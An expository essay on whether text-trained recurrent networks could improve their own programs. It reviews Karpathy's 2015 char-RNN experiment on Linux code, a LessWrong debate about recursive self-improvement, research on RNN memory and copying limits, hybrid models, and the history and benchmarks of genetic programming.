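# Whether text-trained recurrent networks could improve their own programs, and what genetic programming and execution feedback add

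## The question and the 2015 experiment behind it

Recursive self-improvement is the idea that a computer program might improve itself, and that the improved version would then be better at making the next improvement. In May 2015 Andrej Karpathy, a researcher at Stanford University, published an experiment that gave people a concrete system to apply the idea to. He had trained a small neural network on the source code of the Linux operating system, and it produced new text that looked like C, the language Linux is written in. Some readers wondered whether such a network might one day improve its own code if it were combined with genetic algorithms, which search for solutions through random variation and selection, and allowed to revise its work as programmers do.

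In *Revisiting Karpathy's 'The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Recurrent Neural Networks'*, Thomas (2025) recalls that Karpathy's post went viral. Thomas returned to it to learn what people did before the transformer, the design behind most current language models. The 2015 network had much more limited access to earlier text than a transformer, which can use all of it.

### How a recurrent network writes text

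A neural network is a formula with many adjustable numbers in it. These numbers are its weights: training finds their values, and they are distinct from the code that runs or trains the network. A recurrent network (RNN) reads a sequence one item at a time and carries what it remembers in a state, a list of numbers whose length never changes. In the plainest version, each step computes

$$h_t = \tanh(W_{hh}\,h_{t-1} + W_{xh}\,x_t), \qquad y_t = W_{hy}\,h_t$$

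$x_t$ is the current item, $h_{t-1}$ is the old state, $h_t$ is the new state and $y_t$ is the output. Tanh maps every number to a value between −1 and 1. The three matrices $W$ hold the weights, which stay the same from step to step, so the network can carry information about the beginning of a text only in $h$.

A language model learns to predict the next piece of a text, in this case the next character. Karpathy (2015), in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Recurrent Neural Networks*, explains the training with the word "hello", an alphabet of four letters and a state of three numbers. The word provides four training examples: "h" should lead to "e", "he" to "l", "hel" to "l" again, and "hell" to "o". In Karpathy's illustration, after reading "h" the network gives the letters h, e, l and o the scores 1.0, 2.2, −3.0 and 4.1. The softmax function turns these into probabilities by taking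 the exponential of each score and dividing by the total, which gives about 84% for "o" and 13% for "e", the right answer. Backpropagation then finds, for every weight, the direction in which a small change would raise the score of the right letter and lower the others. Training changes every weight slightly in that direction, which might raise the score for "e" to 2.3, and then repeats the process many times. The network needs its state because the right answer is "l" after the first "l" and "o" after the second, and a network given only the current letter could never get both right.

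To generate text, the program draws one character at random according to these probabilities, feeds it back in as the next input, and draws again. A setting called temperature controls how often it draws less likely characters. The notes to Karpathy's published code, *char rnn*, define temperature as a number that divides the log probabilities before the softmax. The Stanford NLP Group's *Maximum Likelihood Decoding with RNNs* points out that a temperature of 0.5 has the same effect as squaring every probability and rescaling them to add up to one. In the "hello" example, that would raise "o" from 84% to about 98% and cut "e" to 2%. Near zero, the program always takes the most likely character. When Karpathy did this with a network trained on the essays of Paul Graham, an investor, the output kept repeating one phrase about startups. High temperatures produce more variety and more mistakes.

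Karpathy's experiments used a refinement of the basic design, the long short-term memory network (LSTM). Plain recurrent networks are hard to train because the training signal tends to fade or explode as it travels back through many steps. An LSTM keeps a second list of numbers, the memory $c$, next to the state:

$$c_t = f \odot c_{t-1} + i \odot g, \qquad h_t = o \odot \tanh(c_t)$$

The symbol ⊙ means multiplying the lists entry by entry. The network recomputes $f$, $i$ and $o$ at each step, and all their entries lie between 0 and 1. They act as gates, with $f$ setting how much of the old memory stays, $i$ how much of the new content $g$ enters, and $o$ how much of the result appears in the state. Because the new content is added to the old memory, the training signal can pass back through many steps undamaged as long as $f$ stays close to 1. Karpathy, Johnson and Li (2015), in *Visualizing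 and Understanding Recurrent Networks*, trained both kinds of network on 6.2 million characters of Linux source code. With two layers and roughly 400,000 weights each, the LSTM reached an average prediction loss of 0.972 on text it had not seen, against 1.116 for the plain network (lower is better).

### The Linux experiment

Before code, Karpathy had trained networks on increasingly structured texts: essays, Shakespeare, raw Wikipedia pages, and an algebraic geometry textbook in LaTeX, a typesetting language. He first planned to use only the Linux kernel, about 16 MB, but ended up joining every source and header file in the Linux repository into a single 474 MB file. He trained several three-layer LSTMs on this file over a few days, each as large as his graphics card could hold, with about 10 million weights. That size fits the notes to *char rnn*, which give three layers of 700 units as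 the largest network he had trained with the code.

On the surface, the output looked good. The samples contained functions with plausible kernel names, loops, pointer notation, quoted strings and scattered comments. Brackets opened and closed properly, and the indentation was right. When the network occasionally began a new file, it produced the GNU licence character by character, then a list of includes, some macros and the code.

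Beneath its surface, the generated code was mostly incoherent, and Karpathy lists the faults himself. The functions use undefined variables and declare others that they never use. Two functions return values despite being declared to return none. One condition compares a variable with itself, though Karpathy notes that this variable was at least defined. He did not think the code would compile, but he seems to have judged this by eye, since he mentions no attempt to compile it.

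The network's memory cells help explain some of this unevenness. When Karpathy and colleagues looked at single cells, they found one that tracked line length, others that switched on inside quotation marks or comments, and one whose value grew with the depth of indentation. Nobody had programmed these in. The training signal could travel back only 100 characters, yet one cell kept track of a quotation for about 230. But a cell like that essentially has to remember only whether a quotation is open, whereas a network that uses variables correctly has to remember which names a function has declared, and there may be any number of them, each with its own spelling and type.

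The training objective didn't help either. It rewards the network for giving high probability to each next character and averages over all of them. A wrong variable name costs it a few characters' worth of loss in a file of hundreds of millions, while for a compiler the same slip is fatal. Nothing in the set-up ever told the network that one of these errors mattered more than the other. (This is an inference from how the loss works. Karpathy himself blames the mistakes on dependencies that stretch over too much text.)

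In the algebraic geometry experiment, the network generated LaTeX that almost compiled, and Karpathy and his labmate Justin Johnson fixed a few errors by hand until it did. In one sample, the network had opened a proof and closed it as a lemma. The experiment therefore already included a loop of compiling, reading the errors and fixing them, but the two researchers carried it out and the network learned nothing from it.

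### The exchange on LessWrong

In June 2015 somebody posted a link to Karpathy's article on LessWrong, a forum with a long-standing interest in the risks of advanced AI, and added that strong AI might be near. The thread, *[Link]: The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Recurrent Neural Networks*, is short, and its first replies were skeptical. One reader objected that Karpathy himself had called human-level intelligence very far away. Another said the post was one person playing with well-known techniques, not a step towards AI.

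The user skeptical_lurker was more worried, writing that if a system can generate text, the "horrifyingly scary possibility" is that it could generate code and modify its own. skeptical_lurker also mentioned a different experiment, in which a network writes captions for photographs, and said that describing a picture in words seemed similar to writing code that solves a problem. Another user, turchin, replied that the network had generated code, but not its own code.

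The network had learned from Linux files written in C, but the program that trained and ran it was written in Lua. Even if the network had imitated those files perfectly, there would have been no reason to expect it to produce that program.

Baughn disputed an earlier step, arguing that the network's output only looked like code. Baughn thought that, as an example, it was not much better than a Markov chain, which picks each character by looking up what usually follows the last few. Antisuji thought this was unfair because the network kept syntax such as brackets, comments and indentation in order over longer distances, but agreed that neither kind of model understood the code it produced.

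gwern's reply to Baughn is the most useful comment in the thread. How much understanding should anyone expect, gwern asked, given what the network had to work with? It had a long stream of C and nothing else: no output from running programs, no compiled versions to set beside the source, no definitions of the libraries that the code calls. A human who knew nothing about programming might not learn much more from such a stream than to write C-like gibberish. gwern would have found it a better criticism if somebody had asked a recurrent network for programs with specified properties, perhaps working on parse trees, and shown that it could not learn to write them. A parse tree is the nested structure that a compiler recovers from a program's text, in which a loop, say, is a branch and the statements inside it are smaller branches.

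I think the failure in the samples is therefore weak evidence about what a network could do with better information, and for the same reason the samples are no evidence that it could do anything useful.

skeptical_lurker agreed about parse trees and went further. There was already a field of genetic algorithms, so one could look at how those work and combine them with recurrent networks. Humans rarely write code that runs correctly, or even compiles, the first time. The networks could likewise improve a program iteratively. This is a real proposal, although it takes up only a few lines, and it answers the complaint that the 2015 network wrote each character once and never went back. It says nothing about who or what would judge the successive versions.

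### The argument as five premises

Nobody in the thread set the argument out step by step. The following is a fairly generous reconstruction of what would have to be true for the worry and the proposal together to lead to a program that keeps improving itself.

1. *A text model can write programs that work.* Working means doing a stated task, which asks for more than compiling. Baughn denied that the 2015 network did anything of the kind, and Karpathy's own list of faults supports the denial for that network.

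2. *Variation and selection can improve programs.* This is the contribution of genetic algorithms, and of genetic programming in particular, which applies them to programs. A mutation is a small change to a program, usually a random one. Fitness is the score by which the search prefers one program to another. The evaluator is whatever runs a candidate program and returns that score, for instance a set of tests or a timer.

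3. *Running a program yields information that helps to repair it.* gwern's list of what the network lacked points to this premise, and so does skeptical_lurker's remark about programmers. It claims more than the second premise does. A score can show that one version is better than another, whereas an error message may also show which line to change.

4. *The program improved can be the system's own.* This was turchin's point. It is also ambiguous, since a neural network has two candidates for the title of "its own program". One is the code, which can be tiny: Karpathy wrote a minimal version of his in about 100 lines of Python. The other is the weights, some 10 million numbers that no programmer wrote and that hold nearly everything the network had learned about C.

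5. *The improved system is a better improver.* No one in the thread argued for this, but the fear depends on it. A program that makes itself twice as fast has improved, and it may be no better than before at finding the next improvement. Without the fifth premise the process could yield a few gains and then stop.

The first three premises can partly substitute for one another. A generator whose programs work one time in a thousand would be useless to a programmer, but it might be good enough for a search that can test thousands of candidates and has an evaluator that can identify the working one. Error messages could also make up for a weak first draft. So the poor quality of the Linux samples did not settle the question, and Baughn could be right about them while skeptical_lurker was right about what to try next. The last two premises are harder to make up for. Better tests and more attempts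 help a system improve some program, but they don't by themselves ensure that the program is the system's own or that the improved version is better at writing programs.

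## Whether a recurrent network can write code that works

The first premise requires more than code that compiles, since a C compiler will accept a useless function as long as its brackets match, its names are declared and its types agree. Karpathy's Linux samples probably would not even have compiled, and in 2015 people disagreed about how much their resemblance to C mattered.

### The comparison with a Markov model

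Baughn wrote on LessWrong that the network was not much better than a Markov chain, a comparison the computer scientist Yoav Goldberg had already tested. Two days after Karpathy's post, Goldberg was running a character-level Markov model written in about 30 lines of Python, which he describes in *The unreasonable effectiveness of Character-level Language Models*. The model chooses each character based on the previous n characters, where n is the model's order. In Shakespeare's works, for instance, "w" follows "ello" 82% of the time, so the program writes "w" after "ello" with that probability.

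Goldberg thought the imitation Shakespeare from his order-10 model, which saw only the previous 10 characters, was about as good as Karpathy's. Linux code needed longer histories. He called the order-10 code junk, and the order-15 code made some sense but jumped abruptly from one thing to another. At order 20 the model produced credible licence notices, lists of includes and stretches of plausible functions, but brackets and indentation still went wrong. A model that sees 20 characters cannot tell whether a bracket from 200 characters earlier is still open. Goldberg could have added that information by hand. The LSTM impressed him because it had apparently learned to keep track of it without help, though he noted that this assumed Karpathy had not picked out his best samples.

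Critics of the comparison objected that an order-20 model mostly copies its training text. Goldberg trained his on 6.2 million characters, and in a file that size a given run of 20 characters often occurs only once. The model then has only one possible next character, so it reproduces the file until it reaches a run that occurs in several places. Readers who searched for lines from the order-20 samples often found them in real Linux files, and they found the network's lines less often. The critics argued that a fair test would choose the order by how well the model predicts unseen code, and that the best order would probably be 3 to 5. Defenders blamed the copying on a small training text and the lack of smoothing. Smoothing reserves some probability for continuations that never occurred, usually by also using shorter histories.

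Karpathy and colleagues later ran something close to this test, with smoothed models and about 300,000 characters of Linux code kept out of training. The models' prediction loss fell from 1.440 with three characters of history to 1.097 with five and 0.889 with twenty, so the critics were wrong about the best n, at least for smoothed models. The best LSTM, trained on the same text, reached 0.840, and its file took up at most 11 MB, against 3 GB for the order-20 model. The LSTM's advantage in loss is real but modest on average, and the researchers caution that their smoothing method was designed for words and may not suit characters.

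The LSTM gained most on white space and brackets. Its lead in predicting a closing brace grew with the distance to the opening one, up to about 60 characters, and then levelled off. It did badly with names. If a version trained on *War and Peace* failed to predict the letters of "Mary" the first time, it nearly always made the same errors when the name came up again a few words later. Writing a program requires reusing variable names that have just appeared.

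Making the network larger did not seem to solve the problem. When Karpathy and colleagues compared two LSTMs on the novel, the one with 26 times as many weights made about 44,000 fewer errors. About 81% of that reduction came from errors that a lookup table using at most the previous nine characters could have avoided. The researchers suggested letting the model look back at recent text as it makes each prediction, which is roughly what transformers do.

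### What a fixed-size state can compute

Siegelmann and Sontag (1992) prove in *On The Computational Power Of Neural Nets* that a recurrent network with a fixed number of units can simulate any Turing machine. A Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer, has a finite control unit that reads and writes symbols on an unlimited tape.

To see how an unlimited tape fits into a finite network, cut the tape at the machine's current position. Each half then behaves like a stack, a pile of symbols that changes only at the top. The network holds each stack in one number $q$ between 0 and 1, written in base 4, with the digit 1 for a stored 0 and the digit 3 for a stored 1:

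$$\text{push } 0:\ q \to \tfrac{q}{4}+\tfrac14 \qquad \text{push } 1:\ q \to \tfrac{q}{4}+\tfrac34 \qquad \text{pop}:\ q \to 4q-1 \ \text{ or } \ 4q-3$$

The number 0 represents an empty stack. Pushing a 1 gives 0.75, and pushing a 0 on top of it gives 0.4375. To read the top symbol of a stack stored as $q$, the network computes $4q-2$ and clips the result to the range from 0 to 1. Here $4q-2$ is −0.25, which clips to 0, the symbol just pushed. Popping that 0 gives 4 × 0.4375 − 1 = 0.75, the previous stack. These steps use only addition, multiplication by constants and clipping, which the units can do. Siegelmann and Sontag calculate that 1,058 units are enough for a universal machine, one that can run any program.

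Karpathy mentions Turing-completeness in his post, warns readers not to make too much of it, and adds, "In fact, forget I said anything." Thomas takes this as a hint about the size of the state, and the arithmetic supports his reading. Every push uses two more binary digits of $q$, and *On the Practical Computational Power of Finite Precision RNNs for Language Recognition* (Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav, 2018) puts the limit for a 32-bit number at roughly 15 pushed zeros. The theorem also allows the network to compute for any number of steps after reading its input, but in practice networks return a result after every item. Weiss and colleagues also think training is unlikely to find weights that depend on such careful construction.

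*On the Computational Power of RNNs* (2019) shows that a plain recurrent network with finite precision can recognise exactly the languages that a finite automaton can. A finite automaton has a fixed number of states and no tape. A laptop is also one, strictly speaking, because its memory is finite, so being a finite automaton is not a serious limitation in itself. What a network can do in practice depends on how much its state can hold and whether the network learns to use it. If a program nests three kinds of brackets ten deep, there are 3¹⁰ = 59,049 possible sequences of open brackets, and even a small network can hold the 16 or so bits needed to record which one applies.

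Training does find imprecise forms of some of these mechanisms. Weiss and colleagues trained an LSTM with ten units to recognise strings of up to 100 a's followed by the same number of b's. It learned to use memory cells as counters, which still worked for up to 256 of each letter. Beyond that, the network began to accept strings with one b too many. Unlike a programmer's counter, these counters drift because the gates never open or close completely, so the network might add 0.99 for each a and subtract only 0.98 for each b.

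The theorem guarantees only that there are weights with which a recurrent network can run programs. It gives no reason to think that training a network to predict the next character of the Linux source code would produce those weights, or that a network able to run a program could write one.

### Learning to Execute

Some months before Karpathy's post, Zaremba and Sutskever (2014), in *Learning to Execute*, trained an LSTM on programs together with their results, one of the kinds of information that gwern listed as missing from the Linux experiment. The network read a short Python program one character at a time and then had to predict what the program would print. One example sets j to 8584, adds 920 to it eight times in a loop, adds 1500, and prints the result plus 7567, so the correct answer is 25011.

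Zaremba and Sutskever suited the programs to the network by choosing ones that take a single left-to-right pass and a constant amount of memory to evaluate. The programs contained addition, subtraction, multiplication by small numbers, assignments, conditions and single loops. Zaremba and Sutskever excluded nested loops, partly because these can express general multiplication, which takes more steps than the network has. The LSTM had two layers of 400 cells and about 2.5 million weights.

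Training directly on hard programs worked poorly, and starting with easy programs and gradually making them harder was sometimes even worse. The best results came from combining that gradual schedule with programs of random difficulty, so that the network always saw some hard ones. With this method, the LSTM added two nine-digit numbers with 99% accuracy.

The figure is less impressive than it looks because, when the network predicted each digit of an answer, the researchers gave it the correct earlier digits, even if it had got them wrong. They say the scores would almost surely be lower if the network had to produce the whole answer alone. Still, the network learned more than what code looks like. The characters meant nothing to it at the start, and scrambling them consistently, so that every "a" became a "q", for example, made no difference to how well it learned. Whatever it learned about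 plus signs and loops came from seeing programs paired with their outputs. That supports gwern's view that the Linux network lacked information, although predicting a program's output is a different task from writing a program that produces it.

Zaremba and Sutskever also had the LSTM repeat a sequence of 5 to 65 digits, a task with no arithmetic. Showing the network the sequence twice improved its accuracy, and so did reversing the input. The second showing added no new information, so the network must have failed to store some of the digits the first time.

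### Copying and the size of the state

Copying digits is relevant to revising programs because revision is mostly copying. A model that fixes one line of a 500-line file by writing out the whole file has to reproduce the other 499 lines exactly.

Jelassi, Brandfonbrener and colleagues (2024), in *Repeat After Me*, prove that a state of fixed size limits this. Take a state of two bits, which can have four values, and ask the model to copy strings of three letters, each of them a or b. There are eight such strings. Once the model has read one, its output depends only on the state (assuming that it always writes the most probable letter), so it can produce at most four different answers. It must get at least four of the eight strings wrong. In general, for a model with $|S|$ possible states and random strings of length $L$ over an alphabet of $D$ symbols,

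$$P(\text{correct copy}) \le \frac{|S|}{D^{L}}$$

To copy a string of $L$ symbols, each drawn from $D$ possible symbols, correctly at least half the time, a recurrent network needs a state of at least $L\log_2 D - 1$ bits. Doubling the length roughly doubles the memory needed. The formula doesn't include the number of weights, so adding weights doesn't raise this limit on copying unless the state also grows.

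A transformer avoids the limit because its memory grows with the text. It keeps an entry for every earlier token (a character or a short piece of a word), and a mechanism called attention finds and uses the entries that match the current position. Jelassi and colleagues construct a two-layer transformer that copies by finding the earlier place where its last n tokens occurred and writing the token that came next. It can fail only if the same run of n tokens appears twice. For 300 random letters and runs of five, they show that the chance of a repeat is below 1%. Code contains far more repetition than random letters do, so short matches would often be ambiguous. A transformer they trained to copy lost accuracy when the strings contained repeated runs of five tokens or more.

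The size of a recurrent network's state limits how much text it can remember, but Jelassi and colleagues point out that 1,000 numbers of 32 bits each could hold at least 2,000 tokens from a vocabulary of 50,000. Karpathy's network in the Linux experiment had three layers of 700 units and stored two numbers for each unit, which makes 4,200 numbers, or about 134,000 bits. Linux source uses about 100 different characters, at 6.7 bits each, so the state could in principle hold about 20,000 characters of random text, and more of real code because code compresses well. The network therefore had room for the names in the function it was writing, but it had not learned to store and retrieve them.

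*Repeat After Me* also shows that learning fails well before the memory runs out. Jelassi and colleagues compared transformers with two recurrent designs, the LSTM and the newer Mamba (2023). The transformers and Mamba had about 160 million weights each, while the LSTM had 40 million because larger ones were too hard to train. On random strings of up to 300 letters, the transformers learned to copy from a hundredth of the examples that Mamba needed, and the LSTM never learned. They then trained all the models on strings of at most 50 letters until they copied those perfectly, and tested them on longer ones. Both recurrent models' accuracy fell to zero almost as soon as the strings got longer. The transformers' accuracy declined gradually, and one with a special way of marking positions stayed nearly perfect up to 1,000 letters.

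Models trained on ordinary text showed the same gap. Jelassi and colleagues gave a made-up phone book to Pythia, a family of transformers, and to Mamba models of similar sizes, and asked for one person's number. Both families had learned from the same text, and Mamba was generally slightly better at predicting it. Yet once the book had 70 entries or more, the smallest Pythia, with 410 million weights, beat the largest Mamba, with 2.8 billion. So models with similar average prediction loss, the measure on which the LSTM had narrowly beaten the lookup table, can differ greatly in what they can retrieve.

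The order of the input also matters. Jelassi and colleagues had their models find a short sequence in a longer string and report what came after it. When the models were given the short sequence after the string, the recurrent ones did poorly on strings longer than those in training. When they were given it first, they did perfectly, because they could ignore everything that didn't match. For code, this suggests giving a recurrent model the question before the file.

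### Recurrent and hybrid models today

Transformers thus removed the weakness that had spoiled the Linux samples, the failure to look up a name from earlier in the text. They also process a training text in parallel, while an LSTM processes it one item at a time. However, Thomas notes that the computation needed to train a transformer grows with the square of the text's length, whereas a recurrent network's computing time grows only in proportion to the length, and the memory it needs to generate text stays constant. Jelassi and colleagues also cite work in which LSTMs easily kept track of a small changing value over long sequences where transformers failed, and they recommend hybrids that would give recurrent models some form of attention.

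Several models combine recurrence with attention. *Olmo Hybrid* (Merrill, Li, Romero and colleagues, 2026) describes one with 7.7 billion weights. Qwen3.5-4B has 24 recurrent layers and 8 attention layers, and Falcon-H1 runs both mechanisms side by side in every layer.

There is direct evidence that Qwen3.5-4B can write working code. *S0 Tuning* (2026), a paper on adapting hybrid models, built its training data by having the unmodified model write solutions to the first 80 problems in HumanEval, a set of 164 small programming problems with tests. Running the solutions and keeping at most one passing solution per problem left about 48 verified programs. The model wrote them without writing out any reasoning first. It may have had several tries at a problem, so the figure is not a success rate for single attempts. HumanEval has also been public since 2021, so some solutions may have been in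 the model's training data. Even so, these programs ran and passed their tests, which nobody could have expected of the 2015 samples.

Premise 1 therefore holds for a model in which three out of four layers are recurrent, at least for short functions. It is harder to say how much recurrence contributes. The state of the recurrent layers holds 12.6 million numbers, about 3,000 times as many as the state of the 2015 network. By the counting argument, it could store around 13 million random tokens even at 16 bits per number, so the theoretical limit hardly matters at this size. But the largest Mamba models in the copying experiments also had enough room for the text and still copied it badly. The hybrid's eight attention layers may do most of the exact retrieval. Separating the contributions of recurrence and attention on code would require comparing a transformer with a purely recurrent model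 of the same size, trained on the same data and scored by the same tests.

Purely recurrent models for code exist. *Mambalaya* (2026), a paper on making such models run faster, lists Codestral Mamba, which Mistral AI presented in 2024 as specialised in code generation. A product release is weaker evidence than a test score, but a model built for this purpose can probably write short working functions. The copying results don't rule this out, since a short function contains few names to remember.

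Long files are harder, and how well a recurrent model handles them depends partly on how people use it. Jelassi and colleagues observe that humans have very poor memories for sequences but can still translate entire novels because they can look back at the text. A recurrent model could do much the same with a file. To change one line of a 500-line file, it could read the request first, write only the new line, and leave an ordinary program to insert it, without having to copy the other 499 lines.

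## Genetic programming and its record

The argument's second premise was that variation and selection can improve programs. When skeptical_lurker suggested combining recurrent networks with genetic algorithms, researchers had already been using genetic programming to evolve programs for about thirty years, without language models and usually starting from random programs.

### How the search works

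The classic version represents each program as a tree, much like the parse trees that came up on LessWrong. Functions stand at the branching points, and the branches end in terminals, which are inputs and constants. Somebody has to choose both sets before a run. Yuan and Banzhaf (2022), in *Iterative Genetic Improvement*, give a toy example with four functions (add, subtract, test two numbers for equality, and if-then-else) and four terminals (0, 1 and two inputs). One program in this language returns 0 if its inputs are equal and otherwise adds them:

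`ITE(EQ(IN0, IN1), 0, ADD(IN0, IN1))`

The two sets should have closure, which means that every function accepts whatever any other function or terminal might return. Division violates closure because it fails when the divisor is zero, so practitioners usually substitute a protected version that returns a fixed number, such as 1, in that case. The toy language mixes numbers with true-or-false values, so Yuan and Banzhaf allow only changes that keep the types consistent. With closure, every program that the search produces will run, which was not guaranteed for programs generated by Karpathy's network.

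A run then goes as follows.

1. The computer generates a population of random trees of various sizes and shapes, often several hundred or a thousand of them.
2. It runs every program on a set of test inputs and computes its fitness.
3. It selects parents. In tournament selection, the most common method, it draws a few programs at random (seven, say) and takes the fittest of them, so a mediocre program still reproduces if it happens to meet worse ones.
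4. It makes children. Subtree crossover cuts a random branch out of one parent and puts in a copy of a random branch from the other. Mutation replaces a random branch, or a single function or terminal, with a random new one. Some parents pass into the next generation unchanged.
5. It goes back to step 2 with the new generation, and stops when a program reaches the required fitness or the generations run out.

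Suppose the task is to find the formula x² + x + 1, using addition, subtraction, multiplication, x and the number 1. The search never sees the formula. It gets only the correct values at five points, and fitness is the total error at those points, so lower is better. Two programs from the random population might do this well:

| x | Correct value | A: (x × x) + 1 | Error of A | B: (x + 1) + 1 | Error of B |
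|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −2 | 3 | 5 | 2 | 0 | 3 |
| −1 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| 1 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 3 | 0 |
| 2 | 7 | 5 | 2 | 4 | 3 |
| Total | | | 6 | | 7 |

Crossover replaces the final 1 in A with the branch (x + 1) from B. The child, (x × x) + (x + 1), has zero error at all five points, so the run stops.

That cut was lucky. Each parent has five places to cut, so there are 25 ways to put a branch of B into A. Only three give the right formula. Two others reduce the error to 5, six leave it at 6, and 14 make it worse. Mutation is no safer. For example, changing the plus sign in A to a minus raises the error from 6 to 10.

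### From Friedberg to Koza

Koza (2010), in *Human-competitive results produced by genetic programming*, traces the idea to Alan Turing, who in 1948 described a "genetical or evolutionary search" as one route to machine intelligence. Turing had mutation and selection in mind, but not a population or crossover.

In 1958 R. M. Friedberg published an experiment in which a machine tried many programs. For each position in the program, it favoured the instruction that had appeared most often in successful trials. The Harvard Crimson reported that Friedberg had simulated the machine, an imaginary computer named Herman, on an IBM 704, and that it learned from experience. In his summary, Friedberg reported "limited success". On one of the simplest tasks he could think of, the machine failed several hundred thousand times before it first succeeded. If a task combined two such tasks and only a program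 that did both got any credit, the numbers of trials would multiply, so the search would take several hundred thousand times as long.

A year later, in a second paper, *A Learning Machine* (1959), Friedberg, Dunham and North compared the machine with versions that did not score instructions, and concluded that scoring individual instructions can help. They also treated debugging as a special case of search, an idea close to what skeptical_lurker proposed in 2015.

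Cramer (1985) made the step to trees after first designing a language called JB, in which a program is a list of numbered statements that can call one another. Crossover worked badly on JB programs, so Cramer designed a second language, TB, which writes the called statements out in full where they are called. This makes each program a tree, and crossover can exchange whole subtrees. The system cut off programs that ran too long and used the fitness score to limit program size. It succeeded 72% more often than a control at evolving programs that multiply two numbers.

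John Koza, a computer scientist at Stanford University, turned genetic programming into a research field with a report in 1990 and a book in 1992. His central claim was that virtually any problem in artificial intelligence amounts to a search for a computer program, and that genetic programming can carry out that search.

### Human-competitive results

By 2010 Koza had counted 76 results that he called human-competitive. A result qualifies if it meets any one of eight criteria:

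- It matches or improves on a patented invention, or could itself receive a patent.
- It is at least as good as a result that a peer-reviewed journal once accepted as new.
- It is at least as good as one in an archive that an international panel of experts maintains.
- It deserves publication as a new scientific result, however it came about.
- It is at least as good as the latest human solution to a long-standing problem that people have kept improving on.
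- It is at least as good as something that counted as an achievement when somebody first discovered it.
- It solves a problem of indisputable difficulty.
- It wins, or holds its own in, a regulated competition with people or their programs.

Many of the examples were analog circuits. Each program in the population was a set of step-by-step instructions for building a circuit, often starting from a single piece of wire. A simulator calculated how the finished circuit would behave. In one run the goal was a low-pass filter, which lets low frequencies through and blocks high ones. The best circuit in the random first generation had one capacitor, which removed a little of the unwanted signal. The best circuit of the run had seven capacitors and seven inductors arranged in a ladder, and would have infringed a patent that George Campbell obtained in 1917. Jason Lohn, Gregory Hornby and Derek Linden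 evolved antennas in a similar way, using a function that adds a straight piece of wire of a given length at a given angle.

Some of the criteria are generous. Rediscovering Campbell's filter in 1996 counts because the filter was an achievement in 1917. A program that finished in the middle of a field of 34 human-written ones in a robot football competition also counts. Other results are harder to dismiss. Koza's group set out to match six circuits patented in 2000 and 2001, and evolved circuits that did the same job. Only one of them would have infringed the corresponding patent, which suggests that the search was not just rediscovering the patented designs. The group also obtained a patent for evolved controllers and rules for tuning them.

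These results took a great deal of computing. From 1987 to 2002 the group used five computer systems, and the last, with 1,000 Pentium II processors, was about 13,900 times as fast as the first. The first system produced none of the group's 28 human-competitive results, and the last produced 12. Runs for the six recent circuits took 80 hours each, or about 10¹⁷ processor cycles, and the run behind the group's own patent took 28.8 days. Koza concludes that better hardware will keep producing better results. But the group was also improving its methods during those years, so the correlation between computing power and results doesn't show how much of the progress came from hardware.

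Koza also lists the conditions in which he expects the method to do well, including a good simulator, a field that values small improvements, and a problem for which an approximate answer will do. Circuits, lenses and antennas meet these conditions. One capacitor filters a little and one lens focuses light roughly, so even a very poor first design gets some credit, and the search can improve on it. Payroll software is a poor fit because its results must be exact.

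### Genetic programming on beginners' exercises

Thomas Helmuth and Lee Spector published a standard test for evolving ordinary programs in 2015, the year of Karpathy's post. Its 29 exercises come from introductory textbooks, according to *Lexicase Selection of Specialists* (2019), and *Probabilistic Lexicase Selection* (2023) rates them at the level of a beginner programmer. One exercise, Checksum, asks for a program that adds up the character codes of a text, takes the remainder after dividing by 64, adds the code for a space, and prints the corresponding character. A second suite of 25 tasks from coding competitions and programming courses followed in 2021. The search receives example inputs and outputs but no description of the task.

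*Comparing and Combining Lexicase Selection and Novelty Search* (2019) describes the usual evaluation rules. Researchers do 100 runs on each problem, and a run succeeds only if its program passes all of a large set of tests that the search never used. Before this check, software shortens the program without changing its answers on the training examples, because shorter programs are more likely to be right on new inputs.

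Much of the progress on these exercises has come from lexicase selection, a way of choosing parents. Tournament selection usually adds up a program's errors on all the tests. Lexicase selection takes the tests one at a time in random order, keeps only the programs that do best on the first test, then keeps the best of those on the second, and continues until one program remains or the tests run out. In the example with x² + x + 1, program A has the lower total error, so B loses every tournament in which it meets A. But B contains the branch that A needs, and it does better than A at two of the five points. If only these two programs compete, lexicase selection picks B whenever one of those two points comes first, which is 40% of the time.

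According to *Lexicase Selection Parameter Analysis* (2024), lexicase selection beat tournament selection and other methods on problems from both suites, and it seems to keep a wider variety of errors in the population. However, success rates on eight problems from the first suite ranged from about 25 to more than 75 runs in 100.

After GitHub released Copilot, a programming assistant based on a language model, Sobania, Briesch and Rothlauf (2021) compared it with genetic programming in *Choose Your Programming Copilot*. They gave Copilot the text of each exercise, checked up to ten of its suggestions, and took the results for genetic programming from the literature. On the first suite Copilot solved 24 of the 29 problems, 14 of them with its first suggestion. Two families of genetic programming had each solved 25, and a third, which far fewer papers had tested, had solved seven. On the second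 suite Copilot solved 15 of 25 and genetic programming 17.

The near-tie overstates how well genetic programming did, because it got credit for a problem in the first suite if any of 54 papers reported a single successful run. On the six problems in the second suite that only genetic programming solved, fewer than 10% of its runs succeeded. Genetic programming could also take days to find a program that Copilot suggested in seconds, it typically needed 100 or more examples, and the resulting code was often hard to read. Copilot had an advantage too, since its training data probably included solutions to some of these exercises. When Sobania and colleagues typed the first five words of one problem, Copilot completed the description. But it also handled a version of Checksum in which they had changed the numbers and added steps, so it was not relying on memory alone.

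Hernandez, Saini and colleagues (2025), in *GP and LLMs for Program Synthesis*, made a fairer comparison on the second suite. For each task, they made 100 runs of PushGP, which evolves programs in a language designed for the purpose, and 100 queries to GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024. Given only examples, PushGP solved 17 of the 25 tasks at least once and GPT-4o solved 15. GPT-4o solved 18 when it was also given the text of the task, and 13 with the text alone. PushGP and the GPT-4o queries with both examples and text together solved 23.

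The two systems also differed greatly in reliability, which the totals don't show. PushGP succeeded in more than half of its runs on only five tasks, and in three runs or fewer on six of the 17 it solved. With text and examples, GPT-4o was significantly better on ten of the 12 tasks that both could solve. When the researchers cut the examples from 200 to 50, PushGP fell to 14 tasks, while GPT-4o, with the text, stayed at 18. But PushGP solved Snow Day, which GPT-4o never did, however they phrased the prompt. The experiment is also weak evidence about today's language models, since Hernandez and colleagues mention a 2024 study in which Copilot had already solved 20 of the 25 tasks.

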